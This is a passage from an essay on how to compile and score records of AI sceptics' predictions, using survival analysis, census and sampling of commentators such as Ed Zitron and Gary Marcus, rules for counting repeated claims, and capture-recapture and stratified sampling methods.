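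Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, applied this method to claims instead of patients. They took 474 conclusions about liver disease from articles published between 1945 and 1999 and asked liver specialists which were still true, without telling them when the conclusions were published or who wrote them. By 2009, 60% were still true, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false. The estimated half-life of a conclusion was 45 years.

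Their earlier analysis had counted a false conclusion as lasting until the year it was checked. A conclusion from 1945 that was disproved in 1955 would therefore have appeared to last until the check in 2000. After a critic pointed this out, they estimated the year in which each conclusion had become false or obsolete. A compiler of AI predictions should likewise record when AI first did the task, which may be long before anyone updates the scorecard.

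Some claims have already failed by the time they are published. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, a survival analysis of summaries of medical research, found that 7% of them showed signs of needing an update on the day they were published. Similarly, a sceptic may say that AI cannot do something it has already done. The compiler should count such a claim as a failure at age zero, because leaving it out would make sceptics look better informed than they were.

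### What the curve assumes

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that predictions that leave the count are as likely to fail later as those that stay in it. In the example, it assumes that AI will refute the 16 surviving predictions from 2026 in their second year at the same rate as it refuted older predictions in theirs.

Clark and colleagues warn that the method can give false results if patients who join a study late have different prospects, perhaps because treatment has improved. Predictions about AI may well change too. Faster progress would make AI refute new claims sooner, but sceptics whose easier claims have failed may choose harder tasks. A compiler can check for such changes by drawing a separate curve for each year's predictions. In the example, AI refuted 20% of each year's predictions within a year. If it had refuted 20% of those from 2024 but 50% of those from 2026, one combined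 curve would not describe either group.

Predictions can also drop out of a sample for reasons connected with the outcome, just as patients sometimes leave a trial because they are getting worse. A commentator may delete a prediction because it is about to fail. If the compiler stops following deleted predictions, the remaining ones will seem more accurate than the full set. Saving a copy of each prediction at the start lets the compiler keep checking it.

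A survival curve also can't correct for a biased choice of predictions. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used the method on mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, including unsolved ones, and estimated a half-life of 117 years. But people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimate too short, or if it was unusually hard, which would make it too long. A survival curve for the sceptical claims about AI that people still quote would have the same problem.

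## How should one commentator's record be sampled?

Most of a commentator's output is usually online, but a prolific writer makes thousands of statements, and compilers choose which ones to score in very different ways. Several people have scored the predictions of Ed Zitron and Gary Marcus, two of the best-known AI sceptics, using methods that range from collecting blunders to judging every post.

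### A critic's list

Zitron writes a technology newsletter with a reported 80,000 subscribers and has argued there since March 2024 that AI is a financial bubble. Someone who disagreed posted a list of his failed predictions on r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance quickly.

Luu compared one entry in the list with what Zitron had written. The entry was a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, which had not happened. But Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money, so the claim was true. Luu adds that nobody can tell from the list whether the mistake came from bias or was honest.

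Like any list of failures, this one can only establish the minimum number of failed predictions, and each misreading lowers that minimum by one. Luu didn't think the user had picked especially bad predictions and believed there were many more failures to find. He may be right, but we can't tell from the list.

A similar list by simianwords, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, has other weaknesses. Three of its quotations from 2024 make nearly the same claim, that generative AI was close to the limits of its design. One entry is hardly a forecast, because Zitron was relaying a report that traffic to ChatGPT had stalled. Another is ambiguous. Zitron wrote that waiting a year would not truly fix AI video, and simianwords counted this as wrong because the videos had become much better. Someone replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant a viable business, and that OpenAI's video generator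 Sora was already gone.

Critics can make a list of someone's errors more useful by explaining how they found them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives examples of Eliezer Yudkowsky's past errors, and its author later explained that they came from reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the community that worries about AI risk. That reading lowered the author's opinion of Yudkowsky's record. Readers can infer that the list probably over-represents older statements, and that the author did not start out looking for errors.

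### Asking a chatbot for a neutral list

Luu suspected that the Reddit list was biased and wanted an unbiased one. In an earlier review of futurists, he had read whole books and generally stopped when an author began repeating himself. He thought Zitron repeated himself so much that this rule would have ended the search after a few predictions. He therefore asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that didn't favour right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to.

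A chatbot asked in neutral terms for a commentator's predictions can still return a biased list. If it searches the web, it will probably find the posts that other people have linked to and argued about, which may well be the most extreme ones. Nobody knows how likely it is to include an ordinary prediction from the middle of a long newsletter.

Luu concluded that Zitron's resolved predictions had generally been wrong. For example, Google forecast that its Gemini chatbot would reach 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron said this was so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million.

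That prediction is about how many people would use AI, so it is weak evidence of whether Zitron understands what AI can do. Luu included financial predictions for completeness but was more interested in the ones about capability. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) quotes a clear example from the summer of 2024, when Zitron wrongly claimed that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing". The bubble could still burst, though, and a scorecard that combined financial and capability predictions would hide the difference in his accuracy between the two.

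### What the exclusions do

When scoring ChatGPT's list, Luu left out entries that he thought ChatGPT had misread, predictions that nobody could prove false, and predictions that were almost certain to come true. Each of these exclusions can change the failure rate.

Most of the misread entries would have counted as failures under ChatGPT's reading, so leaving them out helps Zitron's record compared with accepting that reading. But if an entry, read correctly, is a prediction that came true, leaving it out hurts his record, and the compiler should count it as a success.

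The near-certain predictions include the one about OpenAI. Luu argues that a company that spends more than it earns must either find money or fail, so predicting that one of these will happen shows no foresight. A commentator could make thousands of such predictions, so that errors become a tiny share of the record. This is a good reason to exclude them, but near-certain predictions nearly always come true, so the rule removes almost only successes.

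To see how much these choices can matter, suppose a chatbot returns 40 statements. Of these, 15 are clear predictions that failed and 5 are clear predictions that came true. Another 5 came true but look like failures only because the chatbot misread them. Five more were near-certain and came true, and nobody can judge the remaining 10.

| Treatment of doubtful entries | Failed | Judged | Failure rate |
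|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the misreadings, leave out the near-certainties | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| Leave out both | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| Correct the misreadings, leave out the near-certainties | 15 | 25 | 60% |
| Correct the misreadings, count the near-certainties | 15 | 30 | 50% |

Accepting the misreadings is an error. The other three treatments are defensible, and they give failure rates from 50% to 75% for the same 40 statements.

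The ten statements that nobody can judge don't affect the rate, but readers should know that they made up a quarter of the list. Leaving out undated predictions can help or hurt the commentator. Luu dropped Zitron's claim that progress towards human-level AI will never happen, which could only have been proven wrong, and a prediction that a company would have to introduce subscriptions, which could only have been proven right.

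Luu also left out false statements about the present, such as Zitron's claim in January 2026 that AI models were basically the same as a year earlier. This was reasonable, because such statements are not predictions, and it kept several more errors out of Zitron's record. But the same rule would give a much worse record to a sceptic who keeps pointing out, correctly, that chatbots make things up. Two commentators' failure rates are therefore comparable only if the compiler applied the same rule to both.

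Luu already knew the outcomes when he decided what to exclude, and he is scathing about Zitron throughout. His exclusions may still be right, but for both reasons readers should be able to see what he removed. A compiler can keep deleted entries on a separate sheet, as AI Impacts did, and one who uses a chatbot should also publish the prompt and the chatbot's original list.

Outside checks can also catch errors. Luu had two chatbots check his post, and they found some minor ones. A reader then noticed that a prediction Luu had taken to be about OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably about an earlier model, GPT-4.5. Luu agreed and corrected the post, adding that Zitron's wording was unclear.

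Zitron does not seem to have replied to Luu directly. He came closest in a *Vanity Fair* interview that *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* describes as soft. The interviewer asked one question about his wrong predictions since 2024, and Zitron answered that he had learned a lot in those two years.

If he has, his newer predictions should be better, but this will be hard to check. Luu found that after November 2025 most of Zitron's predictions were impossible to prove false or still open. Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". A scorecard of his resolved predictions therefore mostly describes his forecasting in 2024 and 2025.

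### Scoring every post

A compiler can avoid choosing among a commentator's predictions by scoring all of them. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) tried to do this for Marcus's Substack newsletter, using language models to extract every testable claim from 474 posts going back to May 2022. This produced 2,218 claims, almost five per post.

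Claude then judged all 2,218 claims on the evidence as of 2 March 2026. ChatGPT judged 164 broader themes using documentation from AI companies. The two sets of verdicts were reconciled afterwards.

The overall verdict was that Marcus had been right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked. He did best when he criticised specific technical faults. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, davegoldblatt gave some results by topic:

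- Of 120 claims about hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up, 57% had support.
- Of 63 claims about an AI bubble, the evidence contradicted 41%.
- The evidence was most strongly against claims that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was "hitting a wall". Marcus nevertheless made such claims more and more often.

The first two topics cover only 8% of the claims, and their percentages measure different things. A claim can also be undecided, so 57% support does not mean that 43% were wrong.

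davegoldblatt also reported that the two models agreed about the clearest groups of claims, such as those on security flaws and the bubble, and disagreed about borderline ones. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the models were not judging the same things. There are about 14 claims for every theme. ChatGPT may be right that AI systems have serious security flaws, but that doesn't confirm each of Marcus's statements about particular products.

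### No human checked the verdicts

Critics in the same discussion objected most to a line in the project's own documentation stating that no human had verified the verdicts. One critic cited a claim that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance software mislead customers and could cause deaths. Claude had marked it as supported, but the dataset did not include Claude's reasons or sources. davegoldblatt replied that there was evidence for the claim, including investigations by the US road safety regulator, but conceded that the dataset contained none of it. He agreed that it was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

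He also acknowledged that it was circular to have a language model judge claims about language models. He argued that the overall pattern is informative even if individual verdicts are debatable. That is true if the mistakes are random and mostly cancel out, but not if Claude keeps making the same kind of mistake, such as marking vague criticism as supported whenever it sounds plausible.

davegoldblatt invited people to look for wrong verdicts and report them. One commenter refused to do work that he thought davegoldblatt should have done himself. Volunteers will also probably check only the verdicts that annoy them, whereas a person checking a random selection would get a fair estimate of how often Claude was wrong.

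### What a census still leaves out

Another objection is that the models extracted many claims that are not predictions, though these may still be worth checking. Commenters on frontpage found supported claims that were obvious or just opinions, including one that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. The dataset labels some claims as descriptive or causal, and many are about the present.

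Easy claims can hide a poor forecasting record. Suppose a commentator makes 60 claims about current faults in AI, 90% of them right, and 40 forecasts, 30% of them right. The overall success rate is 66%, even though most of the forecasts failed. One commenter thought something similar was true of Marcus, and that his small claims are mostly correct but his larger conclusions are not. davegoldblatt called the overall accuracy in his own dataset a distraction. Anyone using that dataset to judge Marcus as a forecaster should first remove the claims that are not about the future, then report results for the rest by topic.

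A census also covers only its sampling frame. Marcus's newsletter began in 2022, but he has said a balanced investigation of his predictions should go back to an article he published in 1998. A census of the newsletter also misses predictions he made only in interviews or on social media.

The date of the census can also affect the verdicts. On 5 November 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". If he is right, some of the roughly 26 bubble claims that the evidence contradicted in March may need a new verdict, though a claim that the bubble would burst by the end of 2025 is still wrong.

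### Marcus's own list

Marcus had scored himself more generously. He posted seven short predictions for 2024 and later announced that all seven were correct. At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two now looked more accurate.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark, from 0 to 1 | Main reason |
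|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models as good as GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were over 20, from more than ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Models that reason step by step were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Unclear, since the leading companies stayed the same |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
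| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies took up AI extremely fast |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | A few companies, above all Nvidia, made huge profits |

The marks add up to 3.25 out of 7, or 46%. Habryka thought 4 out of 7 would also be reasonable and 5 would be a stretch. Marcus called the critique uncharitable and biased.

Marcus and Habryka scored the same seven predictions, so the whole gap between 100% and 46% comes from how they interpreted the predictions. Marcus's choice of list affects what the score can show about the rest of his record. A commentator who makes several lists can announce only the best score. Even a random sample of seven would have a margin of error of more than 35 percentage points.

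Writing down a prediction's opposite is a useful test for vagueness. If the opposite of "price wars" sounds just as plausible in hindsight, the prediction was too vague to score. But the opposite can be worded in more than one way. Habryka took the opposite of modest adoption to be either almost no adoption or some of the fastest in US history, which leaves out everything in between, such as adoption that is quick but not exceptional.

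They disagreed most about GPT-5. Marcus said that it had been risky to predict that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, and that he deserved credit for naming a specific test. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of a release before 2025 at 76%, so he was right about something most forecasters got wrong. Habryka gave him no credit because the prediction began with "no massive advance", and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had appeared by December.

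This dispute is partly about what counts as one prediction. If the words in brackets define what Marcus meant by a massive advance, he made one prediction and it came true, which would raise his score to 4.25 out of 7, or 61%. If they are a separate claim, he made two predictions, one right and one wrong, and his score is 4.25 out of 8, or 53%.

### Whole books

Scorers were judging every prediction in a set, rather than a sample, long before language models made this easy. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Decades later, Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge every item, and *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% were accurate.

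Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident, though he noted that nobody had recorded what other experts expected in 1967. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether 45% is a poor score or a good one on a difficult list. One of the best-rated items was the pervasive use of computers in business, which may already have seemed likely.

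Albright's census covered one list in a long book. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 less likely possibilities and ten radical ones that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. Those ten are negative predictions, and the 45% success rate excludes them. If all ten were right, including them would raise the rate to 50%.

Most of the book is harder to score. Kahn and Wiener described "surprise-free" futures that they warned might be very unlikely, and they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser treats the lists as predictions but not the scenarios. That seems sensible, but a less sympathetic scorer could have counted every scenario as a failed forecast.

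In his review of futurists, Luu also tried to choose the people independently, by using Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of those he reviewed did poorly. Michio Kaku scored 3%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The others had too few predictions that were clear enough or old enough to score.

Luu then picked some good forecasters from memory for comparison, which he admitted could introduce biases. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge at 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%. The gap between the groups shows little about how common good forecasters are, because Luu chose the second group for being good. Caplan also relied mostly on very cautious predictions and on betting against people who had made rash ones.

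Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets only 20 right can still publish an impressive list of successes. A census avoids this selection by scoring all 500 predictions.

Choosing which predictions to score doesn't settle how to mark them. The volunteers who judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 found slightly over 40% true or weakly true. A separate group, described in *Assessing Kurzweil*, found 30% true and 57% false. Luu's 7% is lower still, but he scored a Wikipedia list that may not contain the same predictions.

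### Counting repeated claims

Even a census of a commentator's predictions needs a rule for what counts as one prediction. Suppose a commentator makes 30 predictions once each, 10 of which fail, and repeats another prediction 50 times.

| Counting rule | Failure rate if the repeated prediction fails | Failure rate if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Count each prediction once | 11 of 31 (35%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |
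| Count every statement | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

A prediction that a commentator repeats often will decide their score if every statement counts, but will hardly affect it if each prediction counts only once. Counting every statement lets commentators improve their records by repeating whatever has already proved right, and sceptics who repeat a true complaint about hallucinations every week will look like excellent forecasters.

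Counting each prediction once is the better test of someone's judgement, because repeating a belief fifty times still tests it only once. Counting every statement better measures how much of what the public hears is right.

However, counting each prediction once gives someone who drops a claim when the evidence turns against it the same mark as someone who repeats it for years. The score would not reflect, for example, davegoldblatt's observation that Marcus wrote more about deep learning hitting a wall as contrary evidence accumulated. A compiler can keep this information by listing beside each verdict how many times the commentator repeated the prediction and when they last did so.

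### Moving deadlines

Repeated predictions are harder to count when the deadline moves. The Argument links to six articles in which it says Zitron announced that the bubble was about to burst. If he meant "soon" each time, each later article makes a new prediction, because the first could be wrong and the sixth right.

Suppose a commentator says at the start of every month, for fifty months, that a bubble will burst within a year. If it bursts in the fiftieth month, the last 12 statements are correct and the first 38 are wrong, a failure rate of 76%. But neighbouring statements cover almost the same period, so the fifty statements amount to far fewer than fifty separate tests. If the compiler keeps one statement every twelve months, four out of five fail, or 80%. The failure rate barely changes, but the margin of error grows from about 12 percentage points to about 35, which better reflects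 how little evidence there is.

The commentator's supporters might prefer to treat all fifty statements as a single, correct claim that the bubble would burst. Luu quotes a friend who complains that people defend Zitron this way, calling him early rather than wrong. The defence works only for statements without a deadline, because removing the dates afterwards would count 38 failures as one success.

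The right gap between repetitions depends on the predictions' deadlines. AI Impacts used a ten-year gap, which makes sense for forecasts of human-level AI that look decades ahead but would discard nearly all predictions about the next twelve months.

### Splitting and lumping

Compilers also have to decide how many predictions to count in a passage. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. In a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer who had marked the first part false and the second true doubted that they should count as two predictions. Someone else replied that they were separate claims. Splitting the sentence gives Kurzweil one success out of two, although he was right only that most local roads would stay conventional.

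Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* similarly predicts both that Nvidia's growth will inevitably slow and that the AI story will crumble once it does. The first claim is nearly certain, because no company can grow at the same pace forever. A compiler who scores the two claims separately gives Zitron an easy success alongside the claim that people disagree about.

Splitting a prediction can also turn one mistake into several failures. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* imagined four statements of which the last three depend on the first. If the first is wrong, all four fail, though Kurzweil might count the whole block as one. In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed human hibernation for hours or days separately from human hibernation for months or years. Muehlhauser reports that both were among the four worst-rated predictions in the list. Hibernating for months requires being able to hibernate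 for days, so one mistaken belief produced both failures.

A workable rule is to treat two statements as the same prediction if no possible future would make one true and the other false. Under this rule, fifty claims that a bubble will burst by the end of 2025 count as one prediction, but claims with different deadlines count separately. The two hibernation items also count separately, because short hibernation might have proved possible and long hibernation impossible.

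The compiler can then group separate but closely related predictions into families, work out the failure rate within each family, and average those rates, so that nobody's score depends on how many pieces a passage was cut into. In the bubble example, the 50 monthly statements form one family with a failure rate of 76%. The other 30 predictions, of which 10 failed, each count as a family of their own, so the overall rate is 35%. Counting all 80 statements equally would give 48 failures, or 60%.

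Sorting predictions into families takes judgement too, and someone hostile to the commentator could put all the successes into one family and each failure into its own. The safest course is to write the sorting rule before looking at the verdicts, and to publish the failure rate both by family and by statement.

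## How is a representative sample drawn, step by step?

Scoring every post by one commentator shows little about sceptics in general, and nobody has time to score everything that every sceptic has written, so a scorecard for the whole group needs a sample. Medical researchers have a similar problem with systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question, and they have agreed on what a review should disclose about its search. Survey statisticians have worked out how to draw a random sample and how far its results are likely to differ from those for the whole group.

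*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main standard for reviews, a 27-item checklist. It covers what reviewers should report, not how they should work. A bad review can therefore comply fully, though readers will be able to see its flaws. The checklist was designed for studies of medical treatments, but many of its items suit other subjects.

Suppose someone compiling predictions wants to know how often people were wrong when they said in 2025 that AI agents would not be able to do something. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a multi-step task, such as booking a trip or repairing software.

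### Question, population and frame

The compiler first writes out the question in full: "Of the predictions published in English in 2025 that AI agents would not be able to do a named task by a date no later than 31 December 2026, what share failed?" Every prediction's date will have passed by January 2027, so the compiler can then score them all, whether they held or failed. Because the question asks for a share of predictions, rather than of people or of what the public heard, each prediction counts equally.

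The population is every prediction that fits this description, including those on blogs with a dozen readers. Nobody has a list of them, so the compiler chooses 300 newsletters, news sites, blogs and podcasts with transcripts as a sampling frame. These should come from a directory that already existed at the start of 2025. A directory from late 2026 would favour writers who had become prominent since then, some of them perhaps because their predictions came true.

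This frame leaves out social media, so the result will apply only to published articles and podcasts. If people are more careless on social media, the failure rate there may be higher.

Page and colleagues ask reviewers to name every source and the date they last searched it. The compiler should also save a copy of each web page, in case its author edits or deletes it.

### Search terms that do not mention outcomes

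The compiler then searches the frame for phrases that combine a name for agents, such as "AI agent" or "agentic", with a denial, such as "won't be able to", "can't" or "years away". The compiler leaves out phrases like "aged badly" or "wrong about AI", because searching for them returns predictions that somebody dug up after the predictions had failed.

Task names used as search terms can also reflect known outcomes. If the compiler knows that agents learned to do a task in 2026 and searches for people who said agents couldn't do it, most of the predictions found will be wrong. It's safer to leave task names out of the search, or to take them from a list written before 2025.

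Search engines also tend to put the most-linked pages first, so the compiler should read all the results, or a random selection of them, instead of only the top ones.

Reviewers who follow the checklist publish the exact search they ran in every source, including any filters. The 2009 version required this for only one database. *PRISMA-S*, an extension of the checklist for literature searches, adds the number of records found in each source. If someone repeats the search and gets a very different number, either the original search contained an error or the source has changed.

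### Estimating what the search missed

A method from ecology called capture–recapture can estimate how much a search has missed. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second catch, the second catch probably contains about half of all the animals.

The compiler tries this on six weeks of 2025, chosen at random. The keyword search finds 60 predictions. A colleague who hasn't seen the results looks for predictions by following links from weekly news round-ups, and finds 50. The two lists have 30 predictions in common, so the colleague found half of the first list. If the colleague also found half of everything, there must be about 100 predictions. With M on the first list, n on the second and m on both, the formula is

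**N = M × n / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100**

The two lists contain 80 different predictions between them, so both searches missed about 20.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) used this method in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature* to check a search for clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They compared a database search with a hand search and estimated that there were 160 relevant articles, of which the two searches together had missed only two. For small samples they recommend a corrected formula, (M + 1)(n + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. In the compiler's case it gives 99, with a 95% range of about 84 to 115.

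The estimate depends on recognising when two entries are the same prediction. If the compiler misses five of the 30 shared entries, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimate rises to 120. It also depends on the searches being independent, meaning that a prediction on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Searches for predictions rarely are, because famous predictions are easy to find in any search.

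Suppose there are really 250 predictions, 50 of them famous. Each search finds 80% of the famous ones and 10% of the others.

| | Real number | First search | Second search | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Others | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| All together | 250 | 60 | 60 | 34 | 106 |

The combined estimate is less than half the real number because nearly all of the overlap comes from famous predictions, which makes it look as if both searches found most of what exists. If the searches instead covered different kinds of sources, such as newsletters and podcasts, they would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high.

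One remedy is to estimate each group separately. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* did this when the people in its two sources differed in age, region or other ways. In the table this gives exactly the right answer, but the estimate for the less famous predictions depends on an overlap of two predictions. With an overlap of one, the estimate would have been 400.

Two lists can't show how dependent they are on each other. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, point out that the number missing from every list could be anything unless researchers assume something about the dependence. They suggest assuming a range instead of a single value. The range is for the odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of being on the second list are for a prediction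 that is on the first. For two lists,

**number missed = odds ratio × (only on first × only on second) / on both**

In the compiler's case, this is the odds ratio times 30 × 20 / 30, or 20 times the odds ratio. If the searches are independent, the ratio is 1 and they missed 20. If the ratio could be as high as 3, they may have missed up to 60, so the total is between 100 and 140.

More complicated models also rest on assumptions. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review for which one model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127.

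### Making one search random

The compiler can guarantee independence by making one of the searches a random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this an anchor stream. They used it to count breast cancer recurrences among patients in Atlanta, combining hospital reports with the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. The hospital reports didn't have to be representative, because the random sample didn't depend on them.

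For predictions, this means choosing one in five of all the posts and transcripts from the six weeks at random and reading them in full. Suppose the compiler finds 25 predictions this way, 16 of them already among the 80 and nine new. Each new prediction stands for five, because the compiler read only a fifth of the material. The estimated total is therefore 80 + 9 × 5, or 125, well above the 100 estimated from the two ordinary searches.

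The 95% range is still wide, at about 99 to 151. It would be wider if the new predictions came from only a few posts. The compiler can also add phrases from the nine new predictions to the search.

Capture–recapture estimates how many predictions are missing but not how many of them failed. If 24 of the 80 known predictions failed and 45 are missing, the overall failure rate could be anything from 19% to 55%. A large enough random sample of posts would narrow this range by letting the compiler compare the failure rates of predictions the search missed and those it found.

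Some of the material a search misses also turns out to be irrelevant. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching* reports a review that had found 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 articles (68%) at the first screening, but 42 of an estimated 49 articles (86%) that proved relevant on a full reading.

### Eligibility rules and two screeners

The compiler now needs rules for deciding which of the statements found by the search are eligible. For this question, four are enough:

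- The author must be giving their own view, not reporting someone else's.
- The statement must be about what agents will be able to do, not what they can do now.
- It must name a task specific enough for an observer to tell whether an agent has done it.
- It must have a deadline no later than the end of 2026. Undated predictions go on a separate list.

Someone who doesn't know what happened after 2025 should be able to apply every rule. "Leave out predictions that were too easy" fails this test, because a prediction that came true often looks easy afterwards. If the compiler wants to exclude near-certainties, a better rule would be to leave out a prediction when nobody in the frame had publicly claimed the opposite by the day it appeared.

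Two screeners then apply the rules without seeing each other's decisions, and a third person settles disagreements. If each screener wrongly rejects 10% of the eligible statements and their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject only 1%. In practice the share is higher, because a confusing statement is likely to mislead both of them.

Page and colleagues ask reviewers to report how many people screened each record, whether they worked independently and what automated tools they used. They don't require a second screener, so a blogger who screens alone can meet this standard by saying so, though readers should then trust the borderline decisions less.

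### Hiding names and outcomes

A screener with a low opinion of a critic may accept the critic's failed predictions as clear enough to score and reject the successful ones as too vague. The compiler can reduce this risk by removing the author's name, the publication and the number of readers before the screeners see a statement. Some authors will still be recognisable from their style, so the screeners can note when they think they know who wrote a statement. The compiler can later check whether they treated those statements differently.

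Outcomes are harder to hide from screeners, because the compiler can remove later comments and corrections from the page, but a screener in late 2026 will still know what agents have learned to do since 2025. It helps to have different people screen and score the statements, and to finish screening before scoring begins. The only complete solution is to select the predictions before anyone knows how they turned out.

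The compiler can also test for bias in the screening by scoring a random sample of the rejected statements. Suppose 30% of the accepted predictions failed, but 60% of those rejected as too vague would have failed on any reasonable reading. The screeners may have been protecting the sceptics, or vague predictions may fail more often. The compiler should report both figures.

### Why a language model is not blind

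Language models can screen thousands of statements cheaply, but a recent model's training data may include the outcomes of many of the predictions. Telling the model to ignore those outcomes doesn't remove that information from it.

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater faced the same problem when they tested a system that makes forecasts with language models. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) call it foreknowledge bias, and explain that the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a web search. For example, a model that is supposed to know nothing about events after July 2024 might be asked whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. Even a general search for "Google stock price analysis" can then return an article that contains the answer.

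Limiting the search to older articles doesn't fully solve this, because it is hard to tell when someone wrote or last updated a web page. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results gave away later information. Their system's accuracy score got at most 0.6% worse under pessimistic assumptions about these leaks. But they measured the effect on forecasts, not on the selection of predictions, and their estimate covers only leaks through search.

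Choosing a model by its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data are supposed to end, only partly rules out foreknowledge. Alur and colleagues call a single cutoff date a simplification. They found that only questions still unresolved when the model answers them rule out foreknowledge completely.

Even a slight preference for failures or successes skews the sample. If 30% of the eligible predictions failed, and a model accepts 90% of the failures but only 70% of the successes because it rates the failures as more clearly worded, the failure rate among accepted predictions rises to 36%.

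It is safer to use a model as a first filter, tell it to keep anything that might be a prediction, and have people make the final choice. People should still check a random sample of what the model threw out. Alur and colleagues had people check a model they used to detect leaks. The model had flagged 81 of 502 search results, but 65 of those 81 were harmless, and it had missed nine real leaks.

### Merging repeats

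Page and colleagues distinguish between a study, a report and a record. One study can produce several reports, such as a conference abstract and a journal article, and each report can have records in several databases. In the compiler's search, the prediction corresponds to the study, the article or podcast corresponds to the report, and the search result corresponds to the record. If an article turns up in three searches, the extra results are duplicates and the compiler should count the article once. If the same author makes the same prediction in two articles, the articles are different reports of one prediction.

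If an author makes several predictions that must come true or fail together, the compiler merges them into one. Predictions by different authors remain separate even if they are equivalent, because the question is how often people who made such predictions were wrong.

The compiler has to merge repeats of the same prediction before the draw. If someone published a prediction in 50 articles and the compiler draws from a list of articles, that prediction has about 50 times the usual chance of getting into a small sample.

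### The random draw

Suppose the compiler now has a list of 1,000 distinct predictions and wants to score 100 of them. The simplest method is to number the list and have a computer pick 100 numbers at random. Random number generators start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sample. The compiler should publish the seed and preferably take it from something nobody controls, such as a lottery result on a date announced beforehand.

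Someone who is free to redraw the sample could keep drawing until they liked the result. If 30% of the 1,000 predictions failed, the highest failure rate in 20 draws would typically be about 38%. Even if each of the 20 samples was drawn randomly, the published one would not be a random sample, because it was chosen for its result.

If the sample includes a prediction that nobody can judge, the compiler should report it as unjudged or replace it with the next one from a reserve list drawn at the same time as the sample. Choosing a replacement by hand would let the compiler's preferences influence the sample.

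### Strata and weights

If famous people made 100 of the 1,000 predictions, a simple random draw of 100 would include only about ten of theirs, too few to show how well they did. The compiler can instead divide the list into groups, which statisticians call strata, and draw a fixed number from each. For example, 50 could come from the 100 predictions by famous people and 50 from the 900 by everyone else.

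| | In the frame | Drawn | Failed | Failure rate | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 2 |
| Others | 900 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 18 |

In the sample, 35 of the 100 predictions failed, but this overstates the failure rate in the frame. Famous people's predictions failed more often than others', and they made up half of the sample but only a tenth of the frame. The compiler therefore weights each prediction by the number it represents in the frame, which is 2 for famous people and 18 for others. The 25 failures by famous people then represent 50, and the ten by others represent 180, for an estimated 230 failures out of 1,000, or 23%.

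Drawing equal numbers from each group makes the weighted rate slightly less precise. Its 95% range is about 13% to 33%, a little wider than a simple random sample of 100 would give. But the failure rate for famous people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 30 if only ten of their predictions were drawn. A compiler who doesn't need to compare the groups should draw from each in proportion to its size.

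The compiler has to define "famous" by a fact from before the predictions were made, such as having 100,000 subscribers at the end of 2024. Some people became famous because of what they predicted in 2025, and counting them as famous would make the groups depend partly on the outcome.

### Weighting by audience

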